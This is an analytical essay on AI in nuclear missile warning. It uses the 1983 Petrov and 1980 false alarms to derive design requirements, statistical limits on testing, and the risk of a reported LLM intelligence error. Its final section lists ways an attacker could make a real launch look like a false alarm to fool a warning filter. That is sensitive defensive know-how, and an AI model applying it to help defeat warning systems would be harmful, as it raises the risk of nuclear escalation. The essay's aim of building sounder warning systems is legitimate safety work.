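Chatham House argues that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse data more thoroughly, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites work by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green and by Cox and Williams that shares this hope. It also cites Chyba, Johnson and Futter, who fear that machines will act so quickly that a crisis escalates before people can step in.

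Faster analysis can save only a few minutes. In 1983 Petrov reported a false alarm four to eight minutes after the supposed launch. A program that reached a sound verdict after two minutes would have saved between two and six. It could not have made the radar evidence arrive sooner. *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) makes the general point that machine learning does not let anyone violate the laws of physics. A few minutes still matter when a missile takes thirty to arrive, but leaders will gain them only if military planners don't respond to faster warning by setting earlier deadlines.

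The case for greater accuracy is stronger, though not every proposal would have helped with the known false alerts. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which the Americans were already doing by 1980. She also suggests using AI to detect malfunctions from unusual sensor readings, because technical failures have caused several false alarms. But no sensor was broken in June 1980 or September 1983, so a program that looked only for broken sensors would have accepted both alerts as genuine.

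Agahi also argues that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack. This applies to the Norwegian rocket, which was a real launch. The 1983 alert was a simpler problem because nothing had been launched.

Slovic and Lin (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that AI could help start a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and giving leaders more information than they can absorb, even if it never launches a weapon or recommends a strike. Better accuracy would not solve this problem, because people can misjudge accurate information.

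The main evidence concerns "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share choosing some nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent. Seeing the options together changed people's judgement even though the casualty figures were the same.

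The experiment is good evidence that accurate numbers can leave people unmoved. It is weaker evidence about AI in missile warning, because participants dealt with neither an AI nor an incoming attack. Slovic and Lin support applying the finding to missile warning mainly with the argument that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also places the danger in human decisions, although the article seems to take the opposite view.

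The objection applies mostly to what happens after an alert has reached the leadership. A check that identifies a false alert at the warning centre leaves leaders with one fewer alarming message to misjudge. It does not stop them from misjudging accurate messages, and it makes matters worse if it gives a busy officer another screen to read. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) is more optimistic and presents AI as a remedy for operators' information overload, but the company sells such systems.

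### Design requirements from the 1983 case

Oko's reliability grade combined two questions: whether the signal looked like a launch, and whether the satellite could tell a launch from anything else in that light. In September 1983 the answers were probably yes and no. A warning system should answer these questions separately, because even a small doubt about viewing conditions greatly weakens a report. The likelihood ratio of a report of the highest grade is

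d / [v × f₁ + (1 − v) × f₂]

where v is the chance that conditions are normal and d is the chance that a real launch earns the grade. With no launch, the chance of the grade is f₁ in normal conditions and f₂ when a strong reflection is in view. Take the invented values d = 0.9, f₁ = 1 in 100,000 and f₂ = 0.5. If conditions are certainly normal, the ratio is 90,000. A 1 per cent chance of a reflection cuts it to 180, and a 10 per cent chance cuts it to 18.

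A single confidence score might satisfy DIU's request for one, but it would hide this difference. The estimate of v must also come from a source other than the suspicious signal, such as the sun's angle or, today, a weather satellite's image of high cloud.

A display that grouped reports by their source would have shown Petrov five detections by one sensor, in the same part of the sky and the same light, instead of an alarm that grew as reports accumulated. The data records that DIU asks for would make such a display possible, provided they also show which sensors share the same software.

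A program that merges all the data can also put the same error on every display. In June 1980 the command posts' displays showed different false numbers, which helped officers reject them. A single program behind every display would remove that clue, so at least one display should take its data directly from the sensors.

Fixed physical checks would guard against a different weakness. Chatham House points out that it is hard to understand how a neural network reaches a decision, whereas systems built on explicit rules behave consistently. But Oko's program was also built on rules, so it would repeat the same mistake whenever the same light returned. The best rules to fix in advance describe things an attacker cannot change: a missile climbs and accelerates, and the number launched so far cannot fall.

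These checks should run alongside the learned classifier, and people should be able to see their results. If engineers only feed the climb rate into the classifier, its training data will determine how much weight the climb rate gets, which may be very little if the data include few reflections. The system should also show any disagreement between the checks and the classifier instead of averaging their results. If the classifier puts the chance of a launch at 99 per cent but the bright spot has not moved for ten seconds, an average might look like moderate confidence in a launch when one of the two methods is badly wrong.

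Sometimes a system should report that it cannot tell whether an alert is real. The Soviet command post's "Attention" signal allowed for this, but not when Oko had given the alert its highest grade. Podvig faced a similar problem when he made a mistaken or premature count of Russian satellites, using an indicator that had worked well for one generation of satellites on another that behaved differently. He took four days to say that he was unsure, but a warning officer has only a few minutes to make that judgment.

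A "cannot tell" result would be more useful if it included the time when the next sensor could detect the missile. A program can calculate this from the reported launch site and the positions of the radars. The officer would then know how long to wait for better evidence, and would be less likely to mistake "cannot tell" for "probably false".

Officers also need to see the images behind a verdict, and their instructions must let them act on what they see. Petrov said his instructions did not. Showing the images need not overwhelm officers with data. A short clip of the bright spot, with the path of a typical rocket drawn over it, would let an officer see within seconds whether the spot was climbing.

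*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A language model makes different errors from a sensor program, but in missile warning, too, someone has to compare the conclusion with the evidence before others act on it.

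Soviet engineers could have met most of these requirements with the equipment they had. The main exception is a reliable estimate of viewing conditions. Modern methods could improve that estimate, given recordings of enough reflections, and modern sensors could also supply a second view.

### How much testing can establish

Nobody can test a warning system on the event it exists to detect. Even false alarms, which testers can study, are hard to rule out. Suppose a program fails on a share p of independent trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. With 95 per cent confidence, testers can exclude any value of p for which such a clean record would be less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

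e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million requires three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 4.7 million.

An Oko satellite scanning every 3.5 seconds would make three million scans in about four months, but those scans are far from independent. If the weather over the missile fields produced one independent scene an hour, three million scenes would take 342 years. To show that a system produces less than one false alarm a century, testers would have to run it for 300 years without a false alarm.

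By the same formula, 300 correctly detected launches would put the rate of missed attacks below 1 per cent. But these would all be test launches, usually of one missile in peacetime, and the result would apply only to launches like them. Chatham House calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. There is very little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals.

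Engineers can simulate three million scenes quickly, including large attacks. The resulting bound applies only to the kinds of scene that the simulator produces. If a share g of real scenes are of a kind it leaves out, the program might fail on all of them, and the bound becomes roughly

p ≤ 3/n + g

With g at one in 10,000, three million perfect simulated trials guarantee only that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 10,000. With nine million scans a year, that could mean 900 false alarms annually. The real rate would probably be much lower, but the test could not show it. Oko's engineers would no doubt have simulated aircraft and city lights, and a program could have passed all those tests without being shown a sharp reflection. Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. In its call, DIU asks suppliers to document their training and test data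 and how they generated it, which would at least let evaluators look for what is missing.

Replaying old false alerts tests a program on real errors, including errors that a simulator might leave out, but there are too few of these alerts to prove much. If a program handled ten of them correctly, its failure rate on alerts of that kind would probably be below 26 per cent. The Americans may have more material, since Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections that might have threatened North America between January 1979 and June 1980. If the recordings survive and a program handled all of them correctly, the same calculation would put its failure rate below about 2 per cent.

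Programmers must test the program on recordings they did not use to build it, which is difficult with an alert as famous as Petrov's. Engineers could change the replay by moving the sun or adding enough bright clouds to produce 200 reports. A program that had only learned to reject five missiles from Montana would fail this test.

### An attacker who imitates a false alarm

All these bounds assume that nobody chooses the inputs to exploit the program's weaknesses, which an attacker would try to do. A program that rejects one real launch in a million because of an unusual combination of light and position has excellent average performance, but an enemy who can find and reproduce that combination can make it fail every time.

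How much a filter helps an attacker depends on how hard it is to imitate what the filter rejects.

| Reason for doubting an alert | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The sun is near the line of sight | Launch at that hour |
| There are only a few missiles | Launch a few first and the rest later |
| The infrared signature is unfamiliar | Use a new or modified engine |
| The bright spot does not climb | Almost nothing, since a missile has to climb |

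An attacker can easily choose when to launch. The likelihood ratio of about 0.25 for the 50-degree sun-angle warning assumed that an attack would come at a random hour, with a 22 per cent chance of falling in the warning period. If half of all attackers deliberately chose that period, the chance would rise to 61 per cent and the ratio to about 0.68. If all of them did, the ratio would be slightly above 1, and the warning would no longer give any reason to doubt the alert.

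Holding back most of the missiles puts the attacker at a greater disadvantage, because the first few give the other side time to prepare. An unfamiliar signature may also be unintentional. If the system compares each plume with those of known missiles, a new type could fail the comparison on its first flight. The system should therefore report a poor match as "cannot tell", never as "false alarm".

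Keeping the filter's rules secret helps only a little, since anyone can calculate the sun's angle. A better defence is to let easily imitated features prompt only a further check, and to lower the alarm level only if the detection also fails a physical test. The Pentagon already treats deception as a sensor problem. In February 2026, it asked companies for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Decoys are harmless objects that look dangerous, whereas the filter would have to catch a real missile disguised as a harmless reflection.

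If an attacker fools the satellite filter, the deception lasts until radars detect the missiles. That takes longer for Russia than for the United States, especially if Olenegorsk is out of service, so a filter that an enemy can imitate is more dangerous for Russia.
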